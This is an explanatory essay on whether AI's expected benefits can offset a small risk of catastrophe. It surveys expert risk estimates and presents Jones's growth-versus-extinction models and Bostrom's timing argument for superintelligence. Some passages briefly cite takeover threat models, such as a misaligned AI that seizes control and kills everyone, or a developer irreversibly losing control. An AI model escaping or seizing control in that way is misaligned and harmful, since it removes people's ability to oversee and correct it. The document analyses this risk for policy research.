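# Whether large expected benefits can justify a small risk of catastrophe from AI

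## The question, the terms and the possible answers

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that oversee them, must decide which systems to train and which to release. Some of these systems may bring large benefits, especially in medicine, but may also have a small chance of helping to cause a disaster that kills a great many people. Economists and safety regulators have long weighed expected gains against expected losses. Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about whether that method still works when a disaster could kill most of humanity.

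Suppose a developer has finished training a model, and tests suggest that medical researchers who use it will find new drugs years sooner. The model's knowledge of biology could also help someone make a pathogen that spreads around the world. The safeguards against that use are good but imperfect, and the developer's best estimate is a 1 in 1,000 chance that releasing the model leads to a catastrophe. One way to decide is netting, which means subtracting the expected harm from the expected benefit and releasing the model if the result is positive.

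### Releasing a model and building superintelligence

That decision concerns one model, but public argument often confuses it with the much larger question of whether anyone should build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at practically every intellectual task. A company can release a model to a few hospitals first, watch what happens and withdraw it, unless it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it run). Nobody knows of a comparable way to withdraw a superintelligence.

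In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that every developer of advanced AI should estimate the total risk its approach poses to society, and halt if that risk exceeds the expected benefit. For superintelligence, however, they see no need for a detailed assessment, because on present understanding "the most likely outcome is disaster". The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long been pessimistic about the outcome, and many researchers would put the odds of disaster considerably lower.

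The larger decision is also beyond any single firm's control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues against building superintelligence for now, and holds that a halt would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate. By September 2026 some developers themselves wanted a slowdown, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), while the Trump administration maintained that the United States could not pause because China would not.

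Confusing the two decisions leads to a wrong comparison of benefits and risks. People do this when they defend the release of a drug-discovery model by citing the end of all disease, or oppose it by citing a 10% chance of human extinction. Both that benefit and that risk belong to the larger decision about whether to build superintelligence. The decisions are still connected, because each release brings in money and experience for the next, stronger model. A company could therefore make a series of separately defensible choices and arrive at superintelligence without ever having directly considered whether to build it.

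### The break-even rule

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Let holding the model back count as zero, which assumes that nothing bad comes of waiting. If the company releases the model, then with probability *p* there is a catastrophe with loss *L*, and with probability 1 − *p* there is none and the world gets the benefit *B*. The expected value of release is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. A company that nets should therefore go ahead if

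(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*

The same inequality gives the highest probability of catastrophe that a benefit can offset: *p* has to stay below *B*/(*B* + *L*).

The benefits and the risk can both be measured in lives, taking the worst case, in which everyone dies. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all of them amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths. Some 170,000 people die every day, so this equals about 48 days of the world's deaths. A model would roughly offset that risk if it prevented all deaths for seven weeks, or one death in a hundred for a little over thirteen years, which does not seem out of reach for a very good medical technology. People who trust this method will conclude that delay leads to many avoidable deaths, while those who distrust it will conclude that it must omit something if it treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone as equivalent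 to seven weeks of ordinary deaths.

The size of *L* depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Here the word means harm on the scale of mass death or worse, with extinction as the extreme case. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a catastrophe with a loss of 820 million lives. At the same 1 in 1,000 risk, the break-even benefit would fall to the number of people who die worldwide in about five days.

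People also disagree about which probability to use for *p*. Absolute risk is the whole probability of catastrophe from a system after safeguards. Marginal risk is what the system adds to the risk that other developers' systems would pose anyway. If a rival already sells a model that gives would-be attackers nearly the same help, a company might put its absolute risk at 1 in 1,000 and its marginal risk at 1 in 10,000. Counterfactual benefit is what the world would lose if the company did not deploy this system now, given the alternatives. If medical researchers can use the rival's model, most of the new drugs will be developed anyway, so the counterfactual benefit is smaller than the whole benefit. A company that compares its marginal risk with its whole benefit accounts for its rivals when estimating the risk but not when estimating the benefit.

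The worked example counts only people now alive, but extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Person-affecting and impersonal views of ethics disagree about whether those possible lives have value. If they do, *L* is far larger than 8.2 billion. The calculation also leaves out consent, though almost none of the people who would bear the risk have agreed to it.

Suppose the company is also unsure about *p*, and thinks 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 equally likely. The average of the two is about 1 in 200, which gives some 41 million expected deaths, or eight months of the world's deaths. A figure of 1 in 1,000, which seems to lie in the middle, would give only seven weeks' worth. Nearly all of the average comes from the higher estimate, so anyone who nets expected harms against expected benefits has to care a good deal about whether the pessimists might be right, even while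 thinking them probably wrong.

### What "small" means in practice

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate *p*, so the published figures are judgments. Nearly all of them concern AI as a whole over years or decades, so they are evidence about the larger decision and only indirectly about any one release. There is much less evidence about single models. Developers mostly rate their own models' risks in words. Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' safety frameworks, dating from 2023 to 2025, and found that none provided for assigning probabilities.

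The most carefully specified recent forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports the views of a panel questioned in May and June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If progress is slow, and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and prompt protective rules. Most of them expect a smaller disaster, and the median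 expert gave a 62% chance that AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher estimates. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the probability of a catastrophic outcome from each of 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. They gave their estimates anonymously over three rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise. If organizations and governments carried on as they were, the panel put the probability above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, including 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical mitigations, it put the probability above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

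Much of the gap between this estimate and the 0.08% to 1% that the other panel gave for 2030 probably comes from their different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted any event that caused at least one million deaths, $100 billion in losses (which a severe hurricane can cause), or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. The Forecasting Research Institute set its threshold at a tenth of humanity, about 820 million people. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

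Individual estimates get more attention than either study. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a post that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post to argue that no data support such numbers. A few lines later it changes the decade to "by 2030", an example of how easily these figures lose their conditions when repeated. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

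Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several more estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the probability at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10% to 25%, though for a catastrophic outcome, not specifically extinction. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks the event is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says of people who give such estimates, "They're just giving you their gut feeling." The numbers also can't be compared directly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no time frame, that "doom" may mean extinction or a permanent loss of control, and that the estimates depend on assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond.

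Estimates in older surveys vary just as widely. Polling on the risks of superintelligence goes back at least to 2012 and 2013, when Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gave a short questionnaire to four groups of experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 forecasters, made up of experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the experts 12%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried experts among them gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

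The most frequently quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers and found a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that critics objected to the survey's framing and thought such speculation distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers reply that they asked about outcomes like extinction in four differently worded questions, and that three gave a median of 5% and one gave 10%. This is a decent answer to the worry about wording, but it gives no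 reason to think the respondents know how likely these outcomes are.

Kauk also put the survey's question to 241 language models. Their answers converged on about 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing their training data, including published expert polls, so their answers shouldn't be counted as an independent estimate.

Excluding outliers, estimates of the risk this century by people who have studied the question range from about one in a thousand to one in five. If the risk is one in ten and the loss is extinction, the break-even benefit is 911 million lives, the number of people who die worldwide in nearly fifteen years. None of these estimates gives *p* for a single release, and the 1 in 1,000 in the opening case is only an assumption.

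### Four answers

Two people can agree on every estimate of benefit and risk and still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk. The same person can also answer differently for the two decisions. They might let benefits freely offset risks when deciding whether to release one model, but refuse to do so for superintelligence.

*Full netting* is the view that any benefit may offset any risk if the expected balance is positive. A developer who holds this view would release the medical model if its total benefits, including revenue as well as cures, outweighed the 8.2 million expected deaths. The view can still be restrictive. Collman and colleagues propose a rule of this form for halting development, and they suspect that an honest count would show an unacceptable risk whether or not it included the benefits.

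*Netting under a limit* is the view that benefits count only once the risk is below a fixed maximum. Safety engineers already use a similar approach. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a traditional scheme with an upper band of risk that nothing can justify, a middle band that operators should reduce where reasonably practicable, and a lower band that they may accept as it is. If the limit were 1 in a million, the developer would have to withhold the medical model until better safeguards brought the risk below that limit, however many drugs the model was expected to yield.

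*Like-for-like netting* is the view that only benefits that prevent deaths or catastrophes may offset a catastrophic risk. A developer applying it would count the lives saved by new drugs but not revenue, convenience or economic growth. Ziosi and colleagues mention a related principle in risk management, "globally at least equivalent", under which an organization may accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much.

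*No netting* is the view that no benefit can justify imposing a real risk of catastrophe. On this view, the developer would withhold the model as long as the risk remained 1 in 1,000, even if the drugs were expected to save more people than the release was expected to kill. The view's implications depend heavily on which risks count as "real", because the probability of catastrophe is never exactly zero, whether or not a model is released.

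## Economic models of growth against extinction risk

Lives saved by a drug can be compared directly with lives lost to a pathogen. But much of the benefit people expect from AI is higher income, and weighing that against a risk of extinction requires an exchange rate between the two. Economists have long had one, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied it to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). His model is a clear case of full netting, because a single planner adds up everyone's welfare and offsets the losses against the gains.

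### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a growth rate *g* and carries a probability *d* that everyone dies. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀ exp(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is exp(−*dT*). To keep the mathematics simple, the society chooses *T* in advance, faces all the risk at once and, if it survives, enjoys the higher consumption forever with no further growth. If *u*(*c*) is the utility a person gets from a year at consumption *c*, and death counts as zero, the planner picks the *T* that maximizes

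exp(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*₀ exp(*gT*))

Setting the derivative to zero gives *d* × *u*(*c*) = *g* × *u*′(*c*)*c*, where *u*′(*c*) is marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more consumption. Now let

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*)*c*)

The society should keep using the AI until *v*(*c*), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, rises to *g*/*d*.

The exchange rate comes from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. United States agencies use roughly that figure when they write safety rules. Divided over the 40 years a 40-year-old has left, it comes to $250,000 a year. Jones puts American consumption at about $40,000 per person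 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, which makes *v* about 6 today.

As a rough estimate, if AI brings 10% growth at a yearly extinction risk of 1%, another year of it adds 10% to consumption and carries an expected loss equivalent to 1% × 6, or 6%, of consumption, so the society should switch it on. At a yearly risk of 2%, the loss is 12%, and the society should leave it off. The same arithmetic applies to releasing a single model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The release would break even if it permanently raised everyone's consumption by 0.6%, about as much as ordinary growth of 2% a year adds in four months.

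How long the AI should stay on depends on how fast *v* rises as people get richer. An extra thousand dollars means less to a rich person than to a poor one, which economists call diminishing marginal utility, while the rich person has at least as good a life to lose. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra income loses its value. When it is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same utility. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much.

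With risk aversion of 2, utility is *u*(*c*) = *k* − 1/*c* for some constant *k*, and marginal utility is 1/*c*², so *v*(*c*) = *kc* − 1. Today's consumption is set to 1 and *v* is 6 today, so *k* is 7 and *v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1. With 10% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, *g*/*d* is 10, and *v* reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. Consumption growing at 10% a year reaches that level in four and a half years, and the accumulated chance of extinction is then a little over 4%.

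The table gives Jones's results for three levels of risk aversion, all with 10% growth.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI use at 1% yearly risk | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction | At 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | Stop at once |

In Jones's model, a planner with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction to make people 55 times richer if they survive. If the yearly risk doubled, the same planner would not use the AI at all. Jones says that the two risk rates are "completely made up", and serious estimates range widely enough to include both.

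The result at 2% is fragile because *v* is only just above *g*/*d*, which is 5. In a later paper, Jones uses a 2023 consumption figure of $56,000. With that figure and the same $10 million value of life, *v* is about 4.5, and a planner with log utility would run the AI for about five years, at a total risk of nearly 10%. A change in an accounting figure should not decide whether to risk extinction, so the table is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for making it.

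### Why even infinite wealth adds little

At risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Because utility is bounded in this way, infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now. A planner whose alternative was today's consumption forever would accept at most a 1 in 7 (14%) chance of extinction to get infinite wealth, because a 6/7 chance of 7 has an expected utility of 6, the same as today's.

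Jones's second model allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which makes the alternative to adopting it better. The planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and extinction can occur only at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner adopts AI if (1 − *p*) × *U*(AI) is greater than *U*(no AI), where *p* is the one-time probability of extinction and *U* is the discounted welfare of everyone alive in each future year. This is the ordinary break-even rule, with *L* equal to *U*(no AI) and *B* equal to *U*(AI) − *U*(no AI). Including ordinary growth lowers the 14% to 7.1%.

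The second model gives the highest acceptable *p*, which anyone can compare with their own estimate. This has the advantage that nobody needs to invent a risk rate to use the model.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
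| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

A planner with risk aversion of 2 would be almost exactly indifferent between developing AI and not developing it if they expected growth to be its only benefit and put the risk of extinction at 5%, the median from the AI Impacts survey.

Log utility has no upper bound, so infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain annihilation. Jones finds this "unappealing" and points out that much of economics uses risk aversion above 1. That is reasonable, but it means the case for more cautious utility functions rests partly on a judgment that log utility's conclusion must be wrong.

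The ceiling is also uncertain. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online extension of Jones's work for effective altruists, Houlden passes on the economist Philip Trammell's objection that how good a life money can buy depends on what there is to buy. A thousand years ago, even unlimited wealth could not buy modern medicines or electronics, so inventions have raised the ceiling before and AI might raise it again. If it rose from 7 to 8, the 14% in the simplest case would become 25%. Economists infer the ceiling from small trades that people make at today's incomes, which is weak evidence about life with unlimited wealth.

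### Longer lives

The right-hand half of the table assumes that AI halves mortality to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. At risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth, this raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29.0%. Jones described the change as one from "4 percent to 25 percent or even more" in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. Diminishing marginal utility does not reduce this benefit, because deaths from disease and deaths from AI are in the same units.

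Simple arithmetic explains most of the jump. Without AI, the weight the planner gives to each future year falls by 2% a year, one percentage point for deaths and one for discounting net of births. The weights add up to 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5% and raises the total to 66.7 years. A 75% chance of 66.7 years is worth 50 years, so the planner would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction for longer life alone.

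The 25% figure depends on some generous assumptions. Mortality falls immediately and permanently when the AI arrives, but never improves in the world without AI, even though the economy there keeps growing. If ordinary medicine would eventually have achieved half of the reduction, and the planner counts that half from the start, the figure drops to about 14%, because only the other half is attributable to AI.

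The model also holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster, and the planner counts the additional people. Jones tests the effect of this assumption with a world in which the same number of people are born every year but live twice as long. A utilitarian who does not discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double lifespans, so the result does not depend on the additional births.

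Giving more weight to distant generations makes the planner more cautious if AI only raises growth, but far less cautious if AI also halves mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk in the case of infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with growth alone, but rises to 91% with halved mortality. This is because the weight on future years now shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI and by 0.05% with it, so the future with AI counts for eleven times as much. The calculation is correct, but it depends on dividing by a number very close to zero, so a slightly different discount rate would give a very different answer. It also requires the lower mortality to last for many centuries. For these reasons, the result seems a poor basis for risking extinction.

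The more moderate results still matter for the choice between full netting and like-for-like netting. A planner with bounded utility would in principle trade any good for any other, but in practice would accept only a few percent of risk for higher income and would accept more only if lives were saved. Nick Bostrom has since applied similar reasoning to the remaining life expectancy of people now alive.

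### Paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks whether money could make it safer, a question that does not arise when a planner can only accept or refuse AI. The paper starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head.

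How much of that to spend depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which extinction has either happened or is no longer a risk. The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. If the person puts no value on future generations, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best spending rate is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 29.5% if the person also values a future population the size of today's.

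None of the inputs is known precisely, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk of zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and about two-thirds of the runs justified at least 1%. In a third of them, the optimal amount was zero, because the risk was very small or spending reduced it too little. Jones notes that optimal spending is also zero when the initial risk is 0.1% and everything else is at its baseline. This is weak support for a single developer spending nothing on safety when its own model carries a 1 in 1,000 risk, because the result depends on an assumed cost of safety across the whole economy, and better safeguards on one model might cost far less for each unit of risk removed.

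In slides from August 2025, Jones made a much smaller claim, that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is "straightforward to justify". This seems to be about as strong a claim as the evidence supports, because many changes to the inputs alter the 15.8% figure but still leave some large sum worth spending.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar view using a wider set of scenarios, in which a misaligned AI that has taken control kills everyone either immediately or much later. Their planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk, and may prefer not to build such an AI if the risk cannot be brought to zero. This result fails only if utility is unbounded, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. The paper leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the risk.

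A constant yearly risk of extinction weakens the case for spending. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that such a risk acts like an addition to the discount rate, since people who may not exist in fifty years have less reason to invest for that date. If the risk from all sources is 1% a year, welfare fifty years away counts for about 60% of what it otherwise would. Someone who believes that humanity faces many dangers should therefore put a lower value on removing one of them. The effect is modest in Jones's baseline, where the danger passes after ten years and most of the value lies in the lives of people already alive.

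### Growth without AI, and the option to wait

Jones's first model leaves out the options of growing in the ordinary way without a dangerous AI or waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden adds both. With 2% growth whenever the AI is off, and with risk spread over time, a planner with close to log utility who faces a yearly risk of 1% should run the AI for 15 years instead of 37. The accepted chance of extinction falls from about 31% to about 14%. In another case, the planner should no longer run the AI at all. These additions make little difference if growth with the AI on is much faster than 10%.

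Waiting has a less consistent effect. Houlden first models a six-month pause that delays AI growth of 30% and lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause makes things worse, because it delays the growth and the planner discounts the future. It helps only if utility has little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%.

If planners can choose how long to pause, and each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by about a tenth, some should wait much longer than six months. A five-year pause lowers the risk to 0.6% a year, and a thirteen-year pause to 0.27%. These planners would accept a risk of 1% a year only if waiting were impossible. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for this exercise, and correcting it revealed worthwhile pauses that were absent from the original results.

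The value of a pause thus depends on how much safety research can achieve during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured this, and builds a model that accounts for the uncertainty. A leading developer divides its growing computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger AI. The starting figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, and has a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of that stronger AI.

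Under one policy, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then repeats the full-speed path. Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its capacity for research that would have taken half its capacity a year earlier, and it can devote most of the rest to safety. This reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers receive nothing in the first two years, but over five years they lose only 13% of the value of AI services.

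Gan declines to convert the services and the risk into one unit, but the figures can be compared with Jones's second table if losing control means extinction. A planner with risk aversion of 2 would refuse a 75% risk whatever the AI offered. The planner would accept an 8% risk if the AI halved mortality, but not if it brought only growth. A year's delay that lowered the risk from 75% to 8% would therefore make the risk acceptable to this planner, provided the AI halved mortality. The 75% is a forecasting group's judgment and much higher than most estimates, and a delay would achieve less if the starting risk were lower.

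Waiting may also carry risks. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that most models treat a society with no growth as perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, growth can shorten the period of danger by bringing protective inventions sooner and making people rich enough to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety. Their argument concerns technology in general, so it does not settle whether to speed up the most dangerous kind of AI research.

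### What the value of life leaves out

Setting the utility of death at zero does not affect the decisions these models recommend, because adding the same amount to the utility of both life and death would change none of them. The $10 million figure determines how much better life is than death, and the problem is using that figure for extinction. It is based on what people will pay to avoid a tiny risk to themselves in a world where their children, their country and everything they have worked on would carry on without them. Nobody has observed what they would pay to prevent all of that from ending as well.

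Jones's planner therefore treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each individual faces the same odds. Jones accepts that many people consider the second worse and that their view could lower the acceptable risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) observes that work of this kind takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, an assumption that could make its estimates of acceptable risk too low.

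### More than one decision-maker

The planner in these models also has the tastes and income of an average American. At risk aversion of 2, a person who lives on half of average American consumption has a *v* of 2.5 and would want to run the AI for about five years at a yearly risk of 2%, accepting a 10% chance of extinction. The average American would want it shut off at once. Someone who consumes twice the average has a *v* of 13 and would refuse even a yearly risk of 1%. Most people in the world are poorer than the average American, so a planner for the whole world might accept more risk than the tables show, if poor people shared in the growth.

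SIEPR quotes Jones's worry that the entrepreneurs who design AI "may not have the average person's risk tolerance" and may be readier to gamble. Competition can also push them to take more risk than they would prefer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed, where speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach human-level AI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which makes disaster more likely once such AI arrives. Above a certain market size, firms in the model race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them.

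## The argument from the lives of people now alive

Jones's planner would accept more risk for longer lives than for higher incomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed an argument that leaves out income and weighs only years of life gained against years of life lost, a form of like-for-like netting. It concerns the larger decision of whether and when to build superintelligence. On some assumptions, it supports going ahead even if extinction is much more likely than not.

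Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that is otherwise fatal. Opponents often compare it instead to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for almost no gain. In Bostrom's comparison, a patient with severe heart disease might live for several months without surgery, with a small risk of death each day that adds up over time. The patient is much more likely to die on the day of the operation, but would gain many more years in better health if it succeeded. A sensible patient considers how dangerous the operation is, how long it can wait and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

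In this comparison, the patient is everyone now alive, and the disease is mostly ageing. The argument depends on four premises. First, without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die, most of them within a few decades. Second, a superintelligence that does what people want could develop medicine that stops ageing and cures disease. Third, launching a superintelligence has some probability of killing everyone at once. Fourth, the right choice is the one that gives people now alive the most expected years of life, adjusted for quality.

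Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". But the two uses of "everyone dies" describe different events. Without superintelligence, the people now alive die over several decades and leave children and grandchildren behind, so humanity as a whole may survive. A failed launch leaves nobody alive.

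### The break-even risk

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom estimates that the average person has 40 years left. For life after superintelligence, he uses the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year. If that rate didn't rise with age, people would live for about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

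Let *x* be the probability that a launch kills everyone immediately. Launching now gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. This is the ordinary break-even rule applied to one person, with a loss *L* of 40 years and a benefit *B* of 1,360. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

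The general formula uses yearly death rates. Let *m*₀ be the death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the highest acceptable risk rises from 97% to 98.6% in one case and from 33% to 67% in the other. The formula also explains Jones's finding that a utilitarian who does not discount the future would accept a 50% risk to double lifespans.

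The same reasoning gives a much less dramatic result for the release of a single model. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone would raise life expectancy if it added more than about 15 days to the average person's life.

Many people have far more or far less than the average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 60 years left should accept a risk of at most 25%, while someone with five years left should accept up to 80%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have an interest in an earlier launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to bring the launch forward.

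### When to launch

A patient who can wait for a better surgeon should not compare surgery today only with no surgery at all. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a rate of 2.5% a year (one in 40) until the launch and 0.07% a year after a successful one. The probability of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by a constant proportion each year as safety research advances, so after *t* years it is *p*₀ exp(−*rt*). A person's expected remaining years of life are then

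(1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The part before the plus sign is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

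If safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is 18.6%. At that level, the gain and the loss from another year of research are about equal. The risk would fall by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during the year and miss a launch that had an 81% chance of success. If the risk starts at 20%, it reaches the threshold in eight months.

The table gives the best delay for several starting risks. It corrects a misprint in the paper, which has 14.3 years where the formula gives 31.4.

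| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

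Long waits make sense in this model only if the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, the risk soon falls enough to launch, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. Even after a long wait, launching can still be extremely dangerous. When the risk falls by only 1% a year, a planner who starts at 80% waits 14 years and then launches with a roughly 69% chance of extinction.

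The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives people the right average lifespan, but it implies that 2.5% of those now alive will die in the coming year, when the actual figure, at 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.76%. With 0.76% in the formula, the best delay for a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year is about eleven years instead of eight months. Death rates will rise as the present population ages, so the best delay is slightly shorter than that, but still around a decade. This seems a serious weakness in the case for haste, and it doesn't depend on changing the paper's ethical assumptions.

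Discounting weakens the case further. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18. The risk at which launching now is no better than never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

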